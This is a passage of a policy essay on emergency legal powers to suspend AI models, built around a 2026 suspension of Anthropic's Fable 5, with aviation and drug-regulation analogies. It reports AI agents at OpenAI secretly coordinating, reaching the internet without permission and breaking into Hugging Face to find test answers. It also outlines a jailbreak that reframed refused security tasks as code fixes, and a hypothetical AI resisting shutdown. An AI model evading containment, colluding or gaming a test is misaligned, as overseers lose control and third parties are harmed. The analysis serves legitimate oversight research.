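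Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists changes including a new Office of AI Security, broader incident reporting and penalties for near misses. The July text would have stopped states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the revised bill sets a minimum that states can exceed.

Two other federal proposals appeared in the autumn. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and released a discussion draft within about two weeks. The outline includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval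 before every release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford note in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that both bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

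Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, but under Anthropic's draft the Secretary of Commerce could not act without a judge. Going to court would take longer in an emergency, though judges can issue temporary orders within hours.

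California may act before Congress does. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and have companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America reports in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

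Bureau of AI, written when the SAFE AI Act was still an outline, objected that neither "emergency" nor "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence officials need. The FRONTIER Act's numerical thresholds are clearer, but officials still have to predict whether a model will cause that much harm.

### Applying both bills to the June facts

Homeland Security could not have used the AI Kill Switch Act against Fable 5 in June, because no covered incident had occurred. The Amazon technique had caused no reported deaths or large losses. The model had not escaped anyone's control, since people had prompted it to do what it did. The definition of a covered incident also excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, which seems to describe the Amazon researchers' work.

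Even if testers proved that anyone could use Fable to attack a power grid, Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident before ordering a suspension. The bill tells the department to consider requiring developers to be able to slow, restrict or suspend a system when there is a credible risk of an incident, but the department could not order them to use that ability before an incident occurred. The testing exclusion may even cover the OpenAI test whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

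Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to find a foreseeable and material risk that Fable would contribute materially to a single incident above the threshold, but no harm would need to have happened yet. The most relevant way Fable could contribute is by helping with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". The word "imminent" adds little, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The risk has to exist now or soon, but the attack itself could be a long way off.

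On the public evidence, the Amazon report falls far short of this. By Anthropic's account, the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known. Nothing suggests that an attack using them would seriously injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", so officials could have argued that the single piece of exploit code was one. They would still have had to meet the harm threshold.

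Anthropic's comparison tests might have helped it less than expected. The bill excludes risks from information already accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". Kimi K2.7 is a foundation model, so its ability to write the same exploit would not trigger the exclusion. The drafters may have wanted to stop developers from excusing one unsafe model by pointing to another. Anthropic could still have argued that help from Kimi is publicly available, or that Fable's contribution was not material. Congress should settle which reading is right.

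A narrow jailbreak could meet the definition if the one behaviour it unlocked was dangerous enough. Suppose testers had used the Amazon technique on the software that runs a national payment system, and Fable had built a working attack that no rival model or other tool could produce. The technique would still have been narrow, but a single attack could plausibly have caused more than $1 billion in damage.

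A determined Secretary could probably have issued a provisional order in June on weaker evidence than this. The restrictions lasted 18 days, under the 45-day limit, so they could have ended without ordinary court review or publication. But the Secretary would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the bypass, or explain in writing why there was no time.

### What a sound order would have said

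On 12 June the government had a credible report but, as far as the public record shows, no independent test of it. This justified urgent testing and a patch, with a suspension held in reserve. A sound order could have had these terms:

- It names Fable 5 and the version tested, and attaches the Amazon prompts and outputs. It states which results government testers have reproduced. It leaves out Mythos 5, whose approved users already had fewer safeguards, unless officials have separate evidence about it.
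- Anthropic has 24 hours to block the technique and start monitoring for accounts that try it. The model stays available to users of every nationality.
- Anthropic gives CAISI access to the model with its safeguards on and off that same day. CAISI has 72 hours to report whether the technique lets Fable do serious damage that other tools cannot.
- If it does, Anthropic limits Fable's security-related coding to verified customers. If the company cannot do this reliably, it suspends public access to the model.
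- Any restriction exempts Anthropic's own staff, government testers and a list of critical users.
- The order expires after 14 days unless officials make a new written finding.
- Officials lift it when the new safeguard stops at least 99 per cent of the test prompts, Anthropic suspends accounts that keep trying, and wrongful refusals stay below an agreed level.
- Anthropic can see the evidence, get a hearing within 48 hours and go to court immediately.
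- The government publishes an unclassified version within three days and puts any secret evidence in an annex for cleared company staff.

The figures are debatable. A biological danger might need more than 72 hours of testing, and 99 per cent would be too low a standard if a single success could be catastrophic. But Anthropic would have known from the first evening what it had to build.

An order also has to state which later models it covers. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, a FRONTIER Act order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a developer from selling the same system under a new name, but it could also apply to a successor that no longer has the problem.

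### Who tests the fix

The developer has to build the fix, but government testers, or evaluators independent of both the developer and whoever reported the problem, should make the final check. They should publish as much of the result as secrecy allows. In June the public learned CAISI's verdict on Fable's new safeguards only from Anthropic.

Rasser would give this work to a statutory agency built on CAISI. The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and Congress would fund it directly so that it did not depend on industry fees. It would check developers' plans for fixing problems, accredit outside evaluators, and review models for 30 days before release. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.

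Rasser argues that Congress has to create both a credible evaluator and a legal power to act on its findings. Without that power, officials will keep using unsuitable laws, and they will base their orders on untested claims if there is no credible evaluator. The July FRONTIER Act supplies the power but leaves the Secretary in control of the evaluation. The agency Rasser proposes would be more independent, though its mandatory reviews could delay some releases. He expects most of the 30-day review to overlap with the developers' own testing, and he thinks companies can plan for a scheduled review much more easily than for a sudden shutdown.

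### Deadlines and the return to service

When a deadline arrives and the testers are still unsure, either the developer or the public has to bear the risk of waiting. Under the FRONTIER Act an order lapses unless the Secretary acts, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it continues. Rasser also favours orders that lapse, and this is the better rule for most suspensions, because otherwise officials could keep a product off the market by doing nothing.

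Letting a suspension lapse is more dangerous when a catastrophe is plausible and testing is slow. Officials could instead let the model return to verified customers, with logging, for another fixed period while testing continues. The FRONTIER Act allows this kind of partial lifting. It also allows unlimited 90-day renewals, though each one needs a new finding. A cap on the total, after which only a court could extend the order, would keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent.

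The developer also needs to know when officials can restrict the model again. The FRONTIER Act bars a second provisional order against similar activity unless the facts are materially different. Lutnick's letter lifting the June controls gave Anthropic no such assurance.

### Keeping critical users running

A hospital or power company may depend on software that calls a model thousands of times a day. The government could exempt such users from the order, with extra logging and limits on what they can ask for. This works if the danger comes from anonymous misuse, but not if the model itself is behaving dangerously.

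Another option is to move these customers to an earlier model. The AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider whether to require this ability, and to consider the risk that an order could disrupt critical infrastructure. Fable's users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 in June because Anthropic was still running it. But an older model may make different mistakes, and the developer may not have enough computing power for a sudden rush of users. If the danger allows a delay of a day or two, officials can give these customers time to test the substitute before the cut-off.

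Customers can prepare for this. Bureau of AI recommends that organisations record how to disable each important AI system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else stops working, and then practise disabling it. Officials need similar information from the largest users to draw up exemptions quickly.

### Do deadlines force hasty findings?

Officials facing a deadline may declare a danger real because they fear what will happen if the order lapses. A short deadline also pushes testers towards what they can measure quickly, which may not be what matters most. Rasser's 72-hour review reduces this pressure by checking a single claim, but it helps less when the danger is new.

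An order's deadline should apply to the restriction rather than the investigation. Testers can continue their work after the order expires, and officials can issue another if the new results justify it.

The more disruptive the remedy, the sooner the order should expire. An order to patch and monitor can last for months because most users will hardly notice it. A full suspension should expire within days or a few weeks. Without a deadline, officials would not have to rush their findings, but customers would have to wait however long the officials took.

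### Is a shutdown mechanism itself a weakness?

Some lawyers and technologists think a built-in kill switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure. An attacker who gained control of the switch could disable every hospital and bank that relied on the model. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a hypothetical rogue AI that changes its servers' passwords and locks out the people trying to stop it. It argues that a kill switch would not solve this problem, and that regulation should focus on testing, secure design and resilience.

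Most of this danger already exists for hosted models. Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline within hours in June, before any law required it to have a shutdown mechanism. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the switch with the company rather than give the government direct control. It also applies only to developers that offer their systems through a hosted service or similar connection, so it would not require a remote off-switch in every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Such a switch would be a much greater vulnerability, and users could probably remove it.

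The main new risk is that someone could forge a government order or pressure one employee into using the shutdown switch. Developers can reduce this risk by confirming orders through a separate channel and requiring two people to approve a shutdown. They can also build separate controls for individual accounts, features and regions, so that one mistake or stolen password does not cut off everyone. At least one control, such as cutting power to the servers or disconnecting them from the network by hand, has to work without the model's cooperation in case the model resists being shut down.

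## Acting too late, too early or on the wrong target

An override can fail even when officials have honest motives and clear legal authority. They may wait until people have died, keep a useful product from people who need it, or restrict something other than the source of the danger.

### Too late: the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In each crash, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

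Aviation authorities grounded the plane only after the second crash:

- 11 March: China and Indonesia
- 12 March: Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union
- 13 March: Canada and the United States

On 12 March the FAA still said it had found no basis for a grounding. It ordered one a day later, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways.

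By then the FAA had known about the problem for months. It had left the final approval of MCAS to Boeing, and its certification engineers reviewed the software in detail only after the Lion Air crash. Some of them first fully understood how it worked during that review, according to an inspector general's report covered by Insurance Journal (2020). On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that referred pilots to existing procedures for a plane that pitches down by itself, according to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019).

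In December an FAA risk analysis found that the MAX fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS, according to Good Morning America. Spread evenly, that is one crash every three years, or about a one in nine chance of another before 12 April 2019, Boeing's target date for a fix. The chance for that winter would have looked even smaller, because airlines were flying only a few hundred of the planes. Officials could therefore persuade themselves that they had time.

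FAA engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have told from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked. Their report was still going through management review when the second plane crashed, according to The Columbian. The fix also took far longer than Boeing had planned, and the FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020.

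The FAA acted late because it treated the plane as safe until somebody proved otherwise, and it depended on the manufacturer for much of the evidence. Meanwhile, it relied on a mild remedy that worked only if pilots diagnosed the fault within seconds. Officials would make the same mistake with AI if they left a dangerous model on sale because the developer had promised a patch and told customers to be careful.

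A regulator may be acting too late if its own analysis predicts another disaster, the date of the fix keeps slipping, or regulators elsewhere act on the same evidence. Another sign visible to outsiders is an official who keeps asking for proof of the exact cause when the question is whether the product is safe enough to use in the meantime.

One remedy is to set a trigger in advance. A regulator could be required to suspend a product, or explain publicly why it will not, once its own analysis shows that the chance of catastrophe before a fix arrives exceeds a set level. Such a rule will sometimes cause unnecessary suspensions. In June 1979 the FAA grounded the DC-10 for five weeks after an engine tore off one in Chicago and 273 people died. Investigators traced the crash mainly to damage during maintenance, so inspections and better maintenance might have been enough, sparing airlines and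 passengers the disruption.

### Too early or too strict: drug approval

Economists have studied the harm done by excessive caution most closely in medicine. From 1938, US companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that the drugs worked, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

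The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the years after it. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and he attributed the whole shortfall to it. He thought the law had done little to protect people from useless drugs, because doctors soon stopped prescribing those anyway. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug spending.

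Critics doubted that the law had caused the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require companies to prove that drugs worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so the American rules might explain a halving of productivity, with the rest due to something common to both countries. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variant of an old pill the same weight as a cure. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had held up.

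Peltzman's defenders could answer that even a halving is a large loss. They could also point out that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old safety law, so the disaster did not show that the country needed the new one.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains why a regulator might be too cautious even if its staff want to help patients. In his account, the FDA protects its reputation, which suffers more from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and Congress holds hearings, while people who die during a delay never learn that the drug could have saved them. The FDA also can't easily withdraw an approval without embarrassment, but it can still approve a delayed drug later.

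Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs more quickly when the losses from delay were more visible, as with diseases that had wealthy patient organisations or got more news coverage. AIDS activists drew attention to these losses in 1988 by surrounding the FDA's headquarters. Patients with an obscure disease and no organisation may therefore wait longer.

Officials may be too cautious if they publish estimates of the harm they prevented but not of the benefits they delayed. Open-ended requests for more data are another sign, especially if nobody can say what result would be good enough.

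Deadlines are the usual remedy for slow reviews. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to finish reviews by target dates. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs approved under the system caused the loss of at most 56,000. However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The fees also make the FDA depend on money from the industry it regulates.

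### What carries over to AI

Officials who restrict a model face the same lopsided blame. Carpenter's finding about organised patients also has a parallel in June 2026, when security experts drew attention to the suspension's harms within days.

The comparison with drugs is weaker on timing because an AI model may be replaced much sooner. A company may sell a drug for 20 years, so a 30-day delay uses up less than half a per cent of its useful life. If a developer replaces its model after six months, the same delay uses up a sixth, and a review as long as a typical drug trial would outlast the model. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic released a cheaper model, Opus 5, in late July, and businesses were soon spending more on it than on Fable 5.

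Users of a delayed model usually still have its predecessor, so they lose only the improvement, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment. Developers can also change a model's safeguards in a few days, so officials can often require a fix where a drug regulator would have to refuse approval.

The harms of a drug fall mostly on the people who take it, who can weigh the risk with a doctor. A model can help its user harm strangers, which is a reason for more caution. But there is no AI equivalent of a clinical trial that measures benefits and harms in the same people, so officials have much less evidence. The drug research therefore supports deadlines and a written estimate of the losses from delay, but it doesn't establish how strict an AI rule should be.

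### Wrong target: an order that shut out everyone

Officials can also restrict the wrong thing even when they act at a reasonable time. CyberScoop reports that in June 2026 officials feared that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. Their order was aimed at foreign nationals but ended up shutting out everyone.

The order would have been too broad even if Anthropic could have checked its users' nationality. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) contrasts it with US sanctions that name a target, such as a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court. The June order named no adversary and applied equally to a British hospital and a hostile intelligence service. It also covered the people best placed to repair the model. Up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born, according to *Will the New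 Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), though some will have become citizens.

A government can catch this kind of error before issuing an order by checking whether the trait used to exclude people matches the danger and whether the developer can tell who has that trait. Nationality failed both tests, because an American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one and the developer could not tell users' nationalities.

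Chavez proposes that when the government restricts a whole model, it should have to justify the breadth of the order and choose the narrowest form that works, such as a limit on particular uses, institutions or users. This takes longer because officials have to ask the developer what it can enforce. Narrow rules also need better identity checks, which reduce privacy and shut out people who cannot prove who they are, and a capable spy service would probably get past the checks.

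### The security experts' open letter

Many security experts thought the order missed its target for a different reason: equally capable models stayed on sale. Alex Stamos organised an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to reverse the order. More than 80 security leaders signed over the first weekend, and nearly 150 had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

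The signers argued that models like Mythos are very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting software flaws, so withdrawing them took tools away from defenders without removing the risk. They also asked that any future rules be based on scientific evaluation, come from a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety requires.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department, was one of the signers. Anthropic had asked her to review the Amazon paper, and she describes the research in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked three Anthropic models to check two sets of code for security problems: open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. The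 researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test whether the repair worked.

Moussouris says this is ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at fixing software. People familiar with Amazon's concerns described the output to Axios as "proofs of concept", meaning code that demonstrates an attack. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a script that checks a fix often has to attempt the attack, and the same script will succeed against any computer that lacks the fix.

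The letter had weaknesses as evidence. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signers had not yet read the paper, so most of them were judging it second-hand. In his interview with Hendrix, Stamos also accepted that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and was especially good at writing working exploits. The signers had a strong case that the demonstrated bypass was minor, but they could not show that a better bypass of Fable would also be minor.

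### Should officials restrict the equals too?

If several models are equally dangerous, officials could restrict them all. Stamos gave this as a reason to doubt the order, saying a consistent standard would ban most commercial models in the United States. But a standard is not wrong just because it covers many products. When a defect affects every car with a certain airbag, regulators recall all of them.

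Restricting all models with similar capabilities can work where restricting only one does not. Suppose criminals can choose among five American models that are equally good at writing exploits. Suspending one would prevent almost no harm, because the criminals would switch to another. Suspending all five could prevent a lot, as long as nothing else is nearly as good.

That condition did not hold for the work in the Amazon report, because a Chinese open model could do the same work. It may hold for harder tasks. If open models are four to seven months behind, as the AI Security Institute found, a common rule could delay attackers for about that long. Stamos suggested written rules covering complete, working exploit chains, not the discovery of individual bugs. He expected Chinese open models to be well past Mythos within a year.

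A rule for every developer would do far more harm than the June order did, because defenders would lose all their best hosted tools at once. Officials would have to let verified security teams keep using those tools, or the rule would mostly help attackers who are willing to use foreign models.

### Did users switch?

Critics of the order predicted that it would push customers towards models the US government cannot switch off. The fullest data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares each developer's share of the tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) that users sent through OpenRouter.

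| Week | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 28.9% |
| 9–15 June (Fable released and suspended) | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% | 24.5% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 25.3% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 22.1% |

The figures don't fully support the analysis's conclusion that Z.ai's new open model, GLM-5.2, took most of what Anthropic lost. The zeros in the table seem to leave out an older GLM model, which already handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 per cent of the traffic. GLM-5.2 also came out during the suspension and cost about a tenth as much as Fable. It would have attracted users even without the suspension, and these totals don't show how many of its users came from Anthropic.

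The shift towards Chinese models had started long before. By April 2026 they accounted for more than half of the OpenRouter traffic tracked in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Those figures count tokens, so they understate the share of spending that goes to developers who charge more per token.

American businesses mostly stayed with Anthropic. Ramp, a corporate spending company, found that 43.5 per cent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points in a month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* adds that first-time buyers were still choosing American developers, although heavy users were spending more on open models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that Anthropic's share rose slightly again in August. But Ramp's index covers only the United States, and foreign customers had much more reason to leave.

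Rivals tried to win over users. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai advertised access without borders and that the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". They regard both companies' model launches as responses to the order. The advertising probably was a response, but developers cannot train a model in a few days, so the models must already have been close to release.

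Many customers may add a second supplier. Stamos relayed the advice of the security engineer Niels Provos that companies should keep an open-weight model as a backup. Some defenders already run one. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers to respond. Customers who add a backup don't count as lost customers, but they can switch to it within minutes, which makes the next US order less effective.

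### How allied governments reacted

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France suggested that Europeans would not buy American AI if they feared Washington might cut it off, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026). Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had shown that it held a "real 'kill-switch'" and was willing to use it. In a cable dated 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to answer such complaints by arguing that there was no "magic button", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

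The same governments also wanted more access to the models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesperson said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, and that an Emirati minister asked Washington to include trusted partners in its decisions. Some G7 leaders reportedly discussed a special channel for vetted allies and companies. Chavez infers that allies would rather have dependable access to American AI than stop using it.

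Their anger has not yet cost US developers much. The larger effect may come through public contracts and infrastructure, which governments plan years ahead. In June, the European Commission had already proposed rules that would steer sensitive public work towards services free of foreign control. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order undercut the administration's campaign to sell American AI abroad.

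### Was a short suspension cheap insurance?

Defenders of the order can reply that the harm was small and worth accepting to rule out a disaster. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers depended on it. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June but then recovered. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that lifting the controls undid half to three-quarters of the damage in its pessimistic forecasts for Anthropic. Its central estimate of Anthropic's value stayed near $1.1 trillion.

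A low cost makes a suspension easier to justify, but only if the suspension works. In the earlier cost example, the possible harm was $50 million a day and the suspension cost $5 million a day. Suppose it cost only $1 million. If the order would prevent 90 per cent of the harm, it is worthwhile once the chance of a real danger passes about 2 per cent, down from 11 per cent. If it would prevent only 10 per cent of the harm, because criminals have other models, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent.

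Some harms also continue after the suspension ends. Fable came back with a classifier that interrupts routine coding more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that every US developer now feels pressure to make its safeguards oversensitive to avoid being singled out by the government. She gives no measurements from other developers, so this is a prediction.

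A government restriction can leave lasting changes in products even after it is lifted. In the 1990s, US export rules led software companies to ship deliberately weak encryption to foreign customers. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak versions. If officials want to claim that a suspension did little harm, they have to count such changes as well as the days offline.

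### A danger that was never released

Officials can act on the wrong target if they watch only the models that companies sell. While they were approving customers for the GPT-5.6 preview, a greater danger was developing inside OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed AI agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software tool and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity crashed the tool. The security team rebuilt it and let testing resume, but those leading the response did not understand that the agents had been cooperating or why that mattered. By 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 went on general sale, the agents were back online. They were trying to pass a very difficult hacking test, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face to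 look for the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm three days later. A research prototype was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release the prototype and had since restricted access to it. The test ran without the safeguards that protect the public version of Sol, and screening Sol's customers could not have prevented the intrusion.

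The incident also resembles the 737 MAX case because people inside the organisation saw a warning sign weeks before the harm and restarted operations without understanding it. Outsiders had even less chance of noticing it. They can look for a rulebook that applies only on the day of release, even though the developer has been running the model for months.

To address this danger, governments would need to regulate how developers isolate and monitor their tests, and require them to report an escape within hours. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that Representative Ted Lieu cited the incident when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, even though the bill's exclusion for structured testing might exempt it. A security executive interviewed in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* sees detection as the main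 problem, because nobody can shut down what they have not noticed. He adds that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as gaining a foothold in someone else's network.

Such rules would slow research, as OpenAI says its own new controls have. They could also make it harder to learn about dangers in advance. Developers turn safeguards off in these tests to find out the worst a model can do, and officials rely on the results. A ban on such testing would reduce the risk of escapes, but everyone would know less about the models on sale.

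### Do orders discourage people from looking for flaws?

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the company privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. This works because the company benefits from hearing first. In June, Amazon's researchers found a way around a safeguard, and within days Anthropic had lost two products. A developer that fears the same outcome might test its models less thoroughly, avoid recording the results, or forbid its partners from testing.

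Earlier controls on software also affected the wrong people. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries on arms and technology exports, added controls on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who later helped to renegotiate them, writes that the wording was broad enough to cover people who report flaws or respond to attacks. In 2015 the legal difficulties led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from running a hacking contest in Japan, where researchers would have shown new flaws to phone makers. In 2017 the members agreed on exemptions for defensive work.

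The evidence since June 2026 is more reassuring. OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' escape, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about encryption weaknesses they had found. However, OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet after Hugging Face went public, and nobody can count the tests that companies decided not to run. Axios found that security experts were more worried that developers would remove abilities defenders use. Observers could watch for vaguer safety reports, fewer published jailbreaks, and contracts that stop cloud partners from sharing what they find.

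Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. The FAA can still order airlines to fix the problem the report reveals.

Governments could offer AI developers similar terms. A company that promptly reports a flaw in its own model would face no fine and would get the first chance to repair it. Officials would keep the power to suspend the model if the danger were serious and the repair failed. The same protection should cover outside researchers and business partners who report in good faith. Some careless companies would escape punishment by reporting a flaw just before somebody else did, so the protection should exclude developers that knew about the flaw and delayed reporting it.

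## Capture, favouritism and retaliation

Some orders go wrong because they serve a private interest or a grudge. A company may want a competitor's product off the market, or an official may want to punish a critic. To outsiders, such an order can look just like an honest mistake.

### What capture is and how to prove it

Capture happens when a private interest steers the decisions of a public authority that should be judging or ignoring it. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they lobby for it, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it. Companies especially want control over who can enter their market. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board,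 which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938.

But a company can also gain from a rule that serves the public. A law requiring airbags enriches airbag makers and still saves lives. Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's caution, and the historian David Moss therefore set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture has to show three things:

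- what the public interest required, in terms that others can challenge
- that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- that the industry intended this and did enough to plausibly explain it

They also reserve the word for policy that goes astray consistently or repeatedly, so it is hard to call one bad order capture. The word also doesn't fit an official who punishes a critic without any company's encouragement. Courts treat that as retaliation, which has a separate legal test.

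Private interests and grudges could distort an override in four ways:

- A rival gets officials to act against a competitor.
- Large developers shape rules that only they can afford to meet.
- Officials go easy on developers because they depend on them for expertise or future jobs.
- Officials use their power over releases to reward friends, punish critics or extract concessions.

### Amazon's conflict of interest

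The June order began with one company's report about another's product. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed his researchers' findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order followed a 24-hour scramble. He calls it "the very definition of capture" when untested corporate claims decide public outcomes.

Rasser describes Amazon as a competitor, and it does sell its own AI models. But it had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and it earns money from hosting Anthropic's models. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

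Amazon therefore had a lot to lose from a suspension. If it owned 10 per cent of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, a 5 per cent fall in that value would have cost Amazon nearly $5 billion. A three-week suspension was unlikely to bring Amazon's own models that much business. Amazon may have had other motives, such as wanting officials to hear about a flaw in a product it hosts before attackers found it. Nothing public shows that Jassy asked for a suspension.

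The evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss's test requires is missing. Officials should still have to ask about such conflicts of interest. They could require anyone who reports a rival's model to declare any investments, hosting contracts and competing products, and to say whether they told the developer first.

### Rules that only large developers can meet

Large developers have a reason to support costly safety rules, because the costs are a heavier burden on smaller competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.04 per cent of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. OpenAI's proposals are consistent with this incentive, since large developers already mostly meet them.

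The thresholds in the leading federal bills exempt small companies, so the rules would burden a challenger that had just crossed a threshold more than a start-up.

The industry has also spent heavily to oppose rules. Carpenter and Moss call such efforts corrosive capture when they weaken regulation against the public interest. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, raised more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the debate.

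New York's RAISE Act is a better possible example of regulatory capture than any federal bill, because Congress has not yet passed one. The governor replaced the act's release ban with reporting duties, which favoured developers, but proving capture would require evidence that lobbying caused the change and that the original ban would have served the public better. The ban might have been difficult to enforce because its standard was vague.

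### Expertise and jobs

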